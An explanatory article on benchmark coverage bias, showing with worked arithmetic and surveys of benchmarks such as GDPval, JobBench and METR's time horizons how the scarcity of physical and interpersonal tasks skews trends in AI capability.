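# Benchmark coverage bias: how unmeasured work, above all physical work, distorts AI capability trends

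## How missing tasks change a summary of AI progress

Benchmark coverage bias is the error in a summary of artificial intelligence (AI) capability caused by systematic differences between tested and untested tasks. Researchers track AI progress mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, used to compare AI systems. For example, a benchmark might contain 500 programming problems and count one as solved when the submitted code passes certain checks. Analysts often combine results from many tasks or benchmarks into a single curve over time, which readers take to show the progress of AI in general. Most of the tasks behind these curves are digital and have answers that are easy to grade. The curves rarely include tasks such as rewiring a house or calming an angry customer. The omission does little harm to the trend if AI improves at the same pace on the missing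 tasks, but otherwise the curve can misstate both how capable AI is and how quickly it is improving.

Nobody can test a system on every possible input, so benchmarks use a set of examples that should be sufficiently representative, as *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. People have long disputed whether these examples are representative. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World* (2020) objected that the makers of influential "general" benchmarks take a closed sample of the world, sorted from one point of view, and treat it as if it captured everything.

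### Coverage, contamination and training to the test

A task family is a group of tasks that call for similar abilities, such as programming, office work or handling objects. A physical task is complete only when a person or machine has moved, handled or changed something in the material world. Laying bricks is a physical task, but scheduling the bricklayers isn't. Some work is only partly physical, such as a repair in which AI gives the instructions and a technician carries them out. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), a list from a research organisation that builds and runs benchmarks, proposes testing whether AI can guide a less-skilled technician through the repair of a broken factory machine, something that seemed out of reach in August 2026.

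Coverage is the share of a defined body of work that a set of benchmarks tests, and it depends heavily on what one counts. O*NET, the US government database that describes occupations by their tasks, activities and skills, divides American work into 1,016 occupations, 2,087 detailed work activities and 18,796 tasks. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional assignments, covers 44 of the occupations, or under 5%, according to Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*. They built a wider suite by matching about 4.5 million public chatbot conversations to O*NET, and found enough real questions for 143 work activities, or 6.9%. By their estimate, an exhaustive search of the same conversations would have reached 38.6%. They then used a language model to write more questions, which extended coverage to every activity and occupation. But all of these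 questions are text, so a suite can cover every occupation without testing one physical task. For roofers, it can test writing a cost estimate but not building a roof.

Two other faults also distort benchmark scores, and people often confuse them with coverage bias. Contamination means test questions or their answers were in the training data, so a system may recall answers it could not have worked out. Training to the test means developers tune a system on material resembling a benchmark, which raises its score more than its ability. "Benchmaxxing" is slang for putting high scores ahead of the abilities they are supposed to measure. Both faults make the score for a tested family of tasks wrong, whereas coverage bias can arise even when every score is right. For example, an uncontaminated, honestly run programming benchmark gives no information about plumbing.

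*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) likens unrepresentative test data to a miscalibrated measuring instrument. It cites an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. A model could answer all of those questions correctly, without cheating, and still be less accurate on facts about the rest of the world.

*AI in 2025*, an essay reviewing that year, guesses with low confidence that real general improvement, hidden contamination, benchmaxxing and intensive training on a small set of narrow tasks each account for a quarter of recent progress. The true shares are unknown. Narrow training contributes to coverage bias because its gains are real but may not extend beyond the tasks that someone chose to train on.

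### The arithmetic

Divide all work into families and number them with k. Let p_k(t) be the success rate of AI on family k at time t. Let w_k be the weight of that family in the benchmarks and v_k its weight in actual work, measured by wages, say, or hours. Each set of weights adds up to one. The measured curve M and the curve for all work T are then

M(t) = Σ w_k p_k(t)

T(t) = Σ v_k p_k(t)

and the error in the level at any date is Σ (w_k − v_k) p_k(t). For the trend, write Δp_k for the change in success between two dates. Subtracting one change from the other gives

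ΔM − ΔT = Σ (w_k − v_k) Δp_k

Each family's contribution to the error is its excess weight multiplied by its improvement. The excess weights sum to zero, so the error disappears if every family improves by the same number of percentage points, no matter how unevenly the benchmarks cover the families. The trend is biased only when improvement is correlated with excess weight across families.

An invented example has three families, with wages as the measure of actual work.

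| Task family | Benchmark weight | Wage weight | Success at start | Success at end | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 70% | 10% | 20% | 80% | 60 |
| Other office work | 25% | 45% | 15% | 50% | 35 |
| Physical work | 5% | 45% | 5% | 10% | 5 |

The measured curve starts at 0.70 × 20 + 0.25 × 15 + 0.05 × 5 = 18% and ends at 69%. With wage weights, the same success rates give 11% at the start and 35% at the end. Measured progress is therefore 51 points, while true progress is 24. The formula splits the 27-point difference by family: software adds 0.60 × 60 = 36, other office work subtracts 0.20 × 35 = 7, and physical work subtracts 0.40 × 5 = 2. Giving software seven times its wage weight adds more than the whole error, and the low weights on the other two families offset a quarter of that increase. Wan and colleagues cite a real count that also shows a large imbalance,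 with maths and coding receiving 39.7% of benchmarking effort while the related occupations make up 3.5% of US jobs.

How serious a 27-point bias is depends on the scale. In points, measured progress is more than twice true progress. As a ratio, the measured curve rises 3.8-fold and the true one 3.2-fold. If the two dates are two years apart and growth is exponential, the doubling time (the calendar time a quantity takes to double) is about 12 months on the measured curve and 14 on the true one. The same data therefore support both "AI is progressing half as fast as it looks" and "the doubling time is off by two months", so a claim about the size of the bias is hard to interpret without its unit.

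The algebra also keeps contamination apart from coverage. Suppose the benchmarks return a score m_k that differs from the true success rate p_k. The total error in the level then splits in two:

M − T = Σ w_k (m_k − p_k) + Σ (w_k − v_k) p_k

Contamination and training to the test belong in the first sum, and coverage bias belongs in the second. If leaked answers add 10 points to the software score at the end of the example, the measured curve rises by 7 points, to 76%. Correcting for the leak brings it back to 69%, which is still 34 points above the true value.

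Either sum can also contain a subtler error, depending on how tasks are grouped into families. GDPval covers occupations such as law and finance, but its tasks are self-contained: the system receives the documents it needs and returns finished work. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, argued on the organisation's podcast that high GDPval scores are good evidence about self-contained digital work but poor evidence about automating whole jobs. If "legal work" is treated as one family, its score is too high. If it is split into self-contained assignments and messier ones, the score for the self-contained assignments is right, but the messier ones have no coverage.

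### What the tested part can establish alone

In the invented example, the summary is easy to correct because all three families have a success rate, so anyone can apply the wage weights. Reweighting fails when a family has no score, but overall success can still be bounded. Suppose that benchmarks test 55% of all work and that AI succeeds at 70% of that work. The tested part contributes 0.55 × 70 = 38.5 percentage points to overall success. The untested 45% contributes between 0 and 45 points, so overall success lies between 38.5% and 83.5%.

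The width of that range equals the untested share, so more testing of the same kind doesn't narrow it. A thousand extra programming problems would make the 70% estimate more precise, but the range would still be 45 points wide. If a crude trial of the missing work showed only that the success rate there is between 0 and 20%, the range would shrink to 38.5–47.5%.

Missing tasks create more uncertainty about trends than about the level of success at one time. Suppose tested tasks make up 55% of all work and AI's success on them rises from 20% to 70%, which adds 27.5 points to overall success. If AI got no worse at the untested work, the overall gain is between 27.5 and 72.5 points. Without that assumption, the result could be anything from a loss of 17.5 points to a gain of 72.5. A loss is hardly believable, but the benchmark data are consistent with one, so ruling it out requires an assumption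 about how AI develops. Other assumptions can narrow the range further. For example, assuming that AI is no better at untested work than at tested work lowers the upper limit on the final level from 83.5% to 70%. This is plausible for physical work, but less obviously so for casual conversation or everyday advice, which few benchmarks test and which AI may do rather well.

### Why the tested tasks are no random sample

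Benchmark designers choose tasks for reasons that mostly favour task families in which AI is about to improve. If they drew tasks at random from all work, a family's weight in the benchmark would correlate with AI's progress in that family only by chance.

The most obvious reason benchmarks leave out some tasks is that they are expensive to grade. Developers want to rerun a benchmark quickly and automatically on each new model, which restricts them to "clean", closed-ended tasks. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) compares this habit to searching under the streetlight. Standard advice to benchmark designers encourages it. Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, by Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, warns that human grading is expensive and suggests that a designer who needs it has no well-formed idea of what good performance is. It adds that if the internet holds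 nothing relevant to a proposed benchmark, the idea may not be very good. This advice is sensible for someone who wants other researchers to adopt a benchmark, but it filters out work like plastering, because very little of what a plasterer does leaves a trace online that a computer could grade.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, while 40.7% used at least some artificial ones, such as questions about the beliefs of characters in made-up conversations. Reusing material can also carry gaps from one benchmark to the next, and 38% of the benchmarks reused existing material, according to the Oxford summary of the paper.

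Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual benchmark format as text-only tasks that are easy to grade and take experts a few hours at most. It argues that this format is obsolete because AI now does so well on such tests. Designers can relax any of these restrictions, but doing so takes more time and money. In one small example, Epoch's staff laid out and labelled the pieces of an IKEA product and asked AI systems which step of the manual first uses each piece. The best models scored about 40%. This task is close to physical work, but it only tests whether models can answer questions about pictures. Testing the assembly itself would require a robot and someone to take the furniture apart after each attempt.

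Designers also favour tasks on which they expect progress soon. A benchmark is of little use for comparing systems if they all score zero for five years or if they all pass. Hendrycks and Woodside recommend removing the parts that AI has already solved and showing, in the paper that introduces a benchmark, that new methods can make progress on it. In *Good Benchmarks*, Bercovich (2026) draws on the making of Terminal Bench, a test of AI agents, and recommends tasks that are hard but solvable and verifiable. The programmer who blogs as ezyang (2025) adds a task to his private test set only if a leading model failed it and he thought a model should have managed it. Choosing tasks of medium difficulty can also make testing more efficient. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compared ways of ranking agents with fewer tasks and found that such tasks work well. Picking the easiest tasks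 did nearly as well mainly where both methods picked the same ones.

Removing tasks that AI already does perfectly or has no prospect of doing is good practice for ranking systems, but it skews the measurement of a trend. Both kinds of task have a change in success rate (Δp) near zero, so removing them leaves only the tasks on which AI is improving fastest.

The way a benchmark is built can also exaggerate later progress. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, the blogger shash42 imagines a developer who gives a pool of tasks to a leading model, discards the 70% it gets right and publishes the rest, so that the model scores 0% on the new benchmark. If a second model has exactly the same ability but its mistakes are independent of the first model's, it will score 70%, and the trend will show a large improvement where there was none. Real models' mistakes overlap considerably, as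 shash42 grants, and many of the discarded tasks would have been easier than those that remained. But if chance played any part in the first model's failures, the later rise in scores will be too steep.

Benchmarks can also influence progress after they are published, because developers train on what they can check. Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, needs a fast and reliable way to tell success from failure, and a benchmark provides one. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei proposes that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He observes that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past decade have answers that people agree on and that a computer can check in seconds, in bulk and with little noise. He also attributes the digital world's lead over the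 physical one to speed of iteration. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), sets similar conditions: a system must be able to start afresh, make many attempts and receive a reward. Resetting a flooded bathroom takes longer than resetting a coding exercise, which a script can do instantly.

According to Karpathy's essay *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2026), the outcome is that laboratories build training environments for tasks close to those in the benchmarks. The incentive is strong. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) says companies reportedly spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to reach top scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Some of this training is aimed at the test itself and inflates scores, but much of it makes AI better at programming or mathematics. Coverage bias then grows even though every score is accurate, because the largest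 gains (Δp_k) are now in the task families with the largest weights (w_k).

How much missing tasks distort a summary of AI progress depends on whether skill at the kinds of tasks AI systems are trained on carries over to other tasks. Some evidence shows that it does, up to a point. In an August 2026 list, Epoch AI reports that AI systems improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers are unlikely to have trained on, and that they program nearly as well in rare languages as in common ones. Epoch AI leaves open how far this extends to tasks that are harder to verify. Wan and colleagues offer a more direct check on text-based work. They ranked ten models on 20 work activities for which they had found plenty of real chatbot questions and on 20 for which they had not, using machine-written questions for both. The rankings agreed closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.86,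 so the missing activities seem to matter little for choosing the best model.

This kind of agreement is only limited evidence that the measured trend is accurate. In the invented example, a better model is better at software, office work and physical work, so all three families would rank models identically. But the gains are 60, 35 and 5 points, and the measured curve overstates progress by 27 points. Correlated scores would remove the bias only if the families also improved by similar amounts.

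### When the bias runs the other way

The error can also be negative. This happens whenever the families with too much weight in the benchmarks improve more slowly than the others. Because success rates can't pass 100%, any family that gets far enough ahead will eventually improve more slowly than the rest. In the next period of the invented example, software goes from 80% to 90%, other office work from 50% to 70% and physical work from 10% to 50%. The measured curve gains 14 points, while the true one gains 28. The measured level ends at 83%, still well above the true 63%, so the curve overstates how capable AI is but understates how fast it is improving.

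In *A consumption basket approach to measuring AI progress*, a July 2025 post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen argued that tests built from hard problems understate AI's progress on what people ask of it. AI was still failing many of these problems, such as those of the International Mathematical Olympiad. But users mostly wanted help with homework, travel plans, recipes or standard legal questions, and AI had become enormously better at these since late 2022. Cowen proposed weighting progress by how people use AI, as statisticians weight prices by a basket of what people consume. The simplest weight would be time spent with the AI, though willingness to pay for each use would probably be better.

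Cowen expected past progress to turn out much larger than other evaluations suggested, and future progress to be smaller than people expected, because a correct answer to an ordinary legal question can't get much better. In an invented example, hard problems have 90% of the weight in tests and 10% in a basket of actual uses, and everyday requests make up the rest of each. If success first rises from 0 to 10% on hard problems and from 40 to 90% on everyday requests, the test score rises by 14 points and the basket score by 46. If success then rises from 10 to 60% on hard problems and from 90 to 95% on everyday requests, the test score rises by 45.5 points and the basket score by 9.5. Test scores have since risen much as in the second stage. By May 2026, Epoch AI counted many of the classic reasoning benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding as saturated, meaning that top models had little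 left to gain on them. It is harder to establish whether everyday uses have levelled off as Cowen predicted, since nobody has tracked a fixed basket of them.

Choosing a fixed set of task weights is hard because people change what they ask for as AI improves. Cowen notes that weights from an early year and weights from a late year can give different rates of progress, a problem that also arises in measuring living standards. More speculatively, he suggests estimating how people will use AI in five years and tracking progress on those uses.

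A consumption basket also differs from the wage weights in T because it covers what people use AI for, which is not representative of everything they do. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) sorted public ChatGPT conversations by occupation and found that the arts, business and finance, programming, mathematics and the sciences were heavily overrepresented relative to the US economy. Only 0.4% of occupations showed AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks. AI may also be able to help with tasks for which it is little used. Wan and colleagues simulated workers using a chatbot, and for 79.4% of the tasks on which they predicted substantial time savings, recorded use of Anthropic's model Claude was low. Weighting by usage would make such tasks count for little and would almost entirely leave out the physical work that people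 don't use chatbots for.

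## What 43 agent benchmarks test, compared with the work people do

Comparing a task family's weight in benchmarks with its weight in actual work requires sorting both into the same categories. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) did this for AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps, in a setting such as a web browser, and look at the result of each action before choosing the next. The researchers gathered 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks and matched them to the occupations in O*NET.

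### Sorting tasks by job and by skill

Wang and colleagues built two taxonomies from O*NET. The first sorts work by domain, or kind of job, into 23 job families, such as business and financial operations. These branch into occupations, such as accountant, and then into tasks, such as preparing adjusting journal entries. Wang and colleagues count 743 occupations and 5,806 tasks that involve using a computer. Those tasks are roughly 31% of all the tasks in O*NET.

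The second taxonomy sorts work by skill, whatever the job. Its four broad categories are information input, mental processes, interacting with others and work output. These divide into nine groups and then into 41 activities, such as "Getting Information". O*NET calls these "work activities" and uses "skills" only for more abstract abilities, such as active learning.

The researchers used government figures on employment and median pay to measure how much work people do in each category. They weighted each job family by either its number of workers or their total pay. For each skill, they multiplied the number of workers in each occupation by O*NET's rating of how important the skill is in that occupation, then added up the results. The total shows how important a skill is relative to others, not how many people use it.

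GPT-5 labelled each benchmark task by taking its instructions and the taxonomy and listing every branch the task involved. A hypothetical task such as "find last month's unpaid invoices and email the customers" might get two domains, accounting and office support, and several skills. GPT-5 gave 77.1% of tasks more than one domain.

Labelling all the tasks would have been expensive and repetitive, so the researchers sampled the larger benchmarks in batches of five until further batches added almost no new kinds of work. This left 10,288 tasks. When they shuffled the sampled tasks 500 times and reapplied the rule, sampling stopped at similar points each time. About 14 of the 12,251 online shopping tasks in WebShop were usually enough. Sampling also kept a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. The three largest contain 68% of all the tasks but make up only 14% of the sample.

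GPT-5 found a valid domain for 91.2% of the tasks and a valid skill for 95.5%. People then checked some of its labels, but the paper describes this check in two different ways. The main text says two annotators reviewed 90 tasks, and agreement was 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. The appendix says three graduate students reviewed 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with 92% of the domain labels and 93% of the skill labels. Agreement of around 90% is good, but the annotators could already see the labels, and it is easier to accept a plausible label than to choose the same one independently. Some disagreements also have no right answer, such as whether building a music recommendation system belongs to media or to computing.

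### Where the tasks cluster

The great majority of the benchmark tasks fall in the computer and mathematical job family, and most of those are programming tasks. Wang and colleagues put this family at 7.6% of US employment, while Wan and colleagues put maths and coding jobs at 3.5%. The figures may differ because the two teams counted different sets of workers. By either figure, benchmarks give programming far too much weight.

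Some other fields are mostly digital but have very few benchmark examples. Management work is 88% digital and has 1.4% of the examples. Legal work is 70% digital and has 0.3%, while architecture and engineering work is 71% digital and has 0.7%. These are shares of 19,179 examples, a total larger than the sample, probably because a task with two domains counts twice. Labelling errors matter most for the smallest fields. If a tenth of the labels were wrong, that would be about 1,900 labels, while legal work has fewer than 60. The true number of legal tasks could easily be twice as high, but it would still be less than 1% of the total.

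The digital percentages are uncertain because a language model had to label each O*NET task either digital or physical, with no third option for dealing with people. Settling a dispute between two employees isn't mainly physical, so the model may well have labeled it digital. Some of the 88% of management work labeled digital may therefore have to be done in person.

Weighting by pay makes the gap in management look larger, since managers earn more than most workers. Weighting by number of workers gives more importance to low-paid jobs such as personal care, which benchmarks also neglect. Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern to convenience, since tests for some kinds of work are easier to write and grade.

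Skills show similar clustering. A disproportionate number of tasks exercise just two of the 41 activities, "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers". The paper's introduction links the overtested skills to less than 5% of US employment, although its separate figures for these two, 3.1% and 2.4%, add up to 5.5%. If all 41 activities were equally important, any two would account for 4.9%, so these two are slightly more important than average in real work, and the imbalance comes from how rarely benchmarks test the other 39.

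Interacting with others is the most obvious gap, since nearly every job involves it and the benchmarks barely test it. The paper classes only two of the 43 benchmarks as social, Sotopia and STSS. Both put language models in made-up social situations, and together they supply 3.3% of the sampled tasks.

The tasks outside the favoured fields also tend to be simple. Wang and colleagues divided tasks into distinct steps using records of agents' attempts, and found few tasks with more than six steps outside computing, business and office work. Agents did best at mental processes and work output, and worse at finding information or coordinating with people. The evidence that success differs between task families is only suggestive, because different benchmarks used different agents.

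### Why the coverage figures flatter physical work

Wang and colleagues define coverage as the percentage of a taxonomy's branches that at least one benchmark task reaches. Together the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the domain taxonomy, which corresponds to 13 of the 23 job families, and 85.4% of the skill taxonomy, which corresponds to 35 of the 41 activities.

Both figures overstate coverage, because one task is enough to count a whole job family as covered. GDPval alone covers 11 job families, and the other 42 benchmarks add only two. Counting by occupation instead of job family also lowers coverage sharply, from 47.8% to under 5% for GDPval.

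The skill figure is especially misleading about physical work, because O*NET defines many activities without distinguishing work done on a screen from work done by hand. A plumber looking for the source of a leak and an agent searching a website for a flight are both "Getting Information," so a benchmark that includes the flight search counts as covering that activity for plumbers too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the physical forms of such skills are underrepresented. Somerstep and colleagues explain that O*NET also sorts work into 332 intermediate activities. Counting those would separate more of the physical forms from the digital ones, and coverage would almost certainly be lower.

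The paper classes two of the 43 benchmarks as physical. The researchers used 50 tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, which tests AI on everyday activities in a realistic simulation. In FieldWorkArena's 440 tasks, an agent studies video, images and documents from places such as factories and warehouses and reports problems such as safety hazards. Neither benchmark requires a machine to move a real object, so strictly speaking neither contains a physical task. Together they supply 0.7% of the 72,342 tasks. Even so, the 50 simulated activities reached nine job families, or 39.1% of all job families.

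Robot testing is more common than this count suggests. Wang and colleagues surveyed robotics benchmarks and found most hard to match to jobs. Many test basic movements, such as grasping or pushing, which are too small to count as occupational tasks. Others show the robot a picture of the goal instead of describing it, so a taxonomy made of words is difficult to apply. Written instructions, where they exist, are often as simple as "pick up trash". The researchers therefore advise caution about their results for physical work, although they did establish that very little robot testing resembles a job.

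### Benchmarks made from real jobs

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and JobBench are made from people's actual work. They test a much wider range of digital work than programming benchmarks do, but all three leave out physical work by design.

For GDPval, OpenAI chose 44 occupations in which people do much of the work digitally, from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. A language model judged which of each occupation's O*NET tasks were mainly physical. Experts then wrote 30 assignments per occupation, 1,320 in total, which take a professional seven hours on average (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). One assignment is to prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Other experts compare the AI's work with a professional's, and the usual score is the percentage of comparisons that the AI wins or ties. The top score was 74% in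 February 2026, and GPT-5.4, released that March, reached 83.0%.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects that people had already finished, most of them freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The projects include animations, building designs and music, and took people 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. An agent receives the brief and the input files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

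The best agent passed 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of that rise probably comes from more generous test conditions. The first tests had a budget of $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, while Fable 5 had $150, up to 24 hours and a second agent to criticise its drafts.

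The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded categories that need physical labour, such as local photography. They also excluded several kinds of digital work, such as search-engine optimisation, which takes too long to show results, and back-end software, which their web-based viewer can't easily display. Projects that involve dealing with clients, such as tutoring, were excluded too. Even the remaining work is expensive to grade. An automated judge tried by the Center for AI Safety passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while human judges passed it on 6.25%.

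*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks that workers would like to hand over to AI. It draws on a survey in which more than 1,500 US workers rated the duties of their own occupations. It covers 35 occupations with high total pay whose workers, on average, strongly wanted automation, and includes only duties that an agent could do digitally and a grader could check. Each of the 130 tasks comes with a folder of source files that may contradict one another. For reporters, GDPval has a task that involves editing a story from a prepared packet of sources, while JobBench has one that requires comparing several years of water-quality records with official limits and working out which communities are at risk.

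JobBench tasks have an average of 35.6 pass-or-fail criteria, grouped into chains. An agent earns credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. Claude Opus 4.7 had the top score, 45.9%, in May 2026. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9%, less than half its GDPval score, but the two scores measure different things, since GDPval compares an AI's work with a professional's and JobBench checks it against a strict list. GPT-5.4 scored 12.1 points higher than GPT-5.3-Codex on GDPval and 5.2 points higher on JobBench, so the choice of test affects the measured trend even within office work.

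On JobBench, Opus 4.7 scored 38.8% on management tasks, its lowest result for any group of occupations, and GPT-5.5 scored 30.5% on them, against 42.7% overall. The management tasks may simply be harder. The lack of management benchmarks is a less convincing explanation, because Opus 4.7 did almost as badly on computing and mathematics, at 39.2%.

Legal work has more tests than Wang and colleagues counted. APEX-Agents, which is not among their 43 benchmarks, has 480 tasks in corporate law, investment banking and management consulting, with many irrelevant files mixed in. Brand and Burnham recorded a top score of 30% in February 2026. Mercor, which makes the test, has since listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 75.5% on its *APEX Benchmarks* leaderboard. That score appears to be for a revised version of the test, so the difference doesn't reliably measure progress.

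The benchmarks still have a gap in interpersonal work. Brand and Burnham point out that in GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, an agent gets one set of instructions and hands in one piece of work. People doing such jobs ask questions, receive feedback and revise. JobBench also leaves out real-time collaboration and long-running work inside an organisation. Burnham's warning about whole jobs also fits the results of a workplace trial by Hong (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee.

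### From uneven coverage to biased trends

The number of tasks in a benchmark is a poor guide to its influence. ColBench has 20,020 tasks, nearly nine times as many as SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software, but SWE-bench is far better known. The makers of a summary curve also choose which benchmarks to include and how much weight to give each. Wang and colleagues' figures are therefore not the weights in any particular curve, and they don't include the rates of improvement that the formula for the error in the trend also requires.

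The count also leaves out the many ordinary question-and-answer tests, because Wang and colleagues considered only benchmarks in which an agent acts over several steps. They note that question-and-answer tests already cover the simpler parts of many neglected domains well. The gap is in testing whether AI can combine those parts.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose benchmark domains by share of GDP or from O*NET. They argue that AI's impact is very uneven and that many tasks already aren't worth the price of the best models, so anyone tracking those models should test them where they will matter most. Their benchmark covers 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity and law, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This is a sensible way to compare expensive models, but the scores are a worse guide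 to work as a whole because the fields were chosen as ones where AI is likely to do well.

The best reason to think the imbalance does little harm is that skill at software may carry over to other work. Wang and colleagues make this point themselves. An agent that can write programs can use them to analyse accounts or check a contract. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) also provides direct evidence of broad progress. It collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 tasks derived from O*NET, and found that AI mostly improves continuously across many tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in narrow areas. This makes it less likely that progress in programming differs greatly from progress in other text-based work. But the study included only text tasks that a language model could attempt, so it doesn't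 show whether the same is true of physical work.

Early signs suggest that some digital skill carries over to robots. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that in November 2026, language models held the top two places in its index of robot-control systems, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Playground sells robot evaluations, and its index ranks these systems against each other, not against human workers. Most of the real-robot tasks the index tracks are still unsolved.

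## METR's time horizon, in software and in other domains

Benchmark scores have no common unit, so 40% on robot tasks and 40% on programming problems can represent very different levels of ability. METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed human working time as the unit. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. For example, a system with a two-hour horizon at 50% has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the system usually finishes much sooner. METR's chart of time horizons against release dates is among the most cited charts of AI progress, and nearly all of its tasks are software tasks.

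### How METR estimates a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, all of which a computer can score. Most came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours. Seven were eight-hour machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench. The researchers wrote the other 66 themselves, each taking a person 30 seconds or less. One of the easiest tasks is to pick out the shell script from four file names, and one of the hardest is to get a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies.

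Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempted most of the tasks against the clock. The length of a task, t, is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each AI agent then tried each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a curve to its results:

p = σ(β (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here p is the probability of success and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at x = 0. When t = h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. METR later put its average at about 0.6, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. With that slope, an agent with a two-hour horizon completes 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks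 and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

The 50% success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third.

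### The doubling time

Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the horizons gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled at almost the same rate.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and re-estimated 14 models. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but the estimates for the earliest models came only from the old tasks. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days on the old suite to 131 on the new one, and for those released since 2024 it fell from 109 to 89. Both suites were used on largely the same models, so most of the difference probably comes from the choice of tasks. The estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions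 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. If a modest change of tasks within software can shorten the doubling time for recent models by about a fifth, measuring a different field could change it far more.

Errors in the human times matter less for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would, however, change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The formula gives reason to expect this, because an error that multiplies every task's human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, leaving the growth rate unchanged. The growth rate would be wrong if the error depended on a task's length, for example because stronger programmers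 attempted the harder tasks. ErnestScribbler had no data to test that.

Equal multiples on the chart also do not represent equal amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analyzed METR's data using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty together. They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

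### A suite that models have nearly finished

By early 2026 the best models could complete most of METR's tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called even the enlarged suite nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. Because there were so few failures to fit a curve to, the 95% interval for that model's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The human completion times were also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or longer and had estimated the rest. In May 2026 METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

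METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) introduces a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace the horizon grows about tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven-month doubling time. An essay from early 2026, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, had already estimated tenfold growth and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

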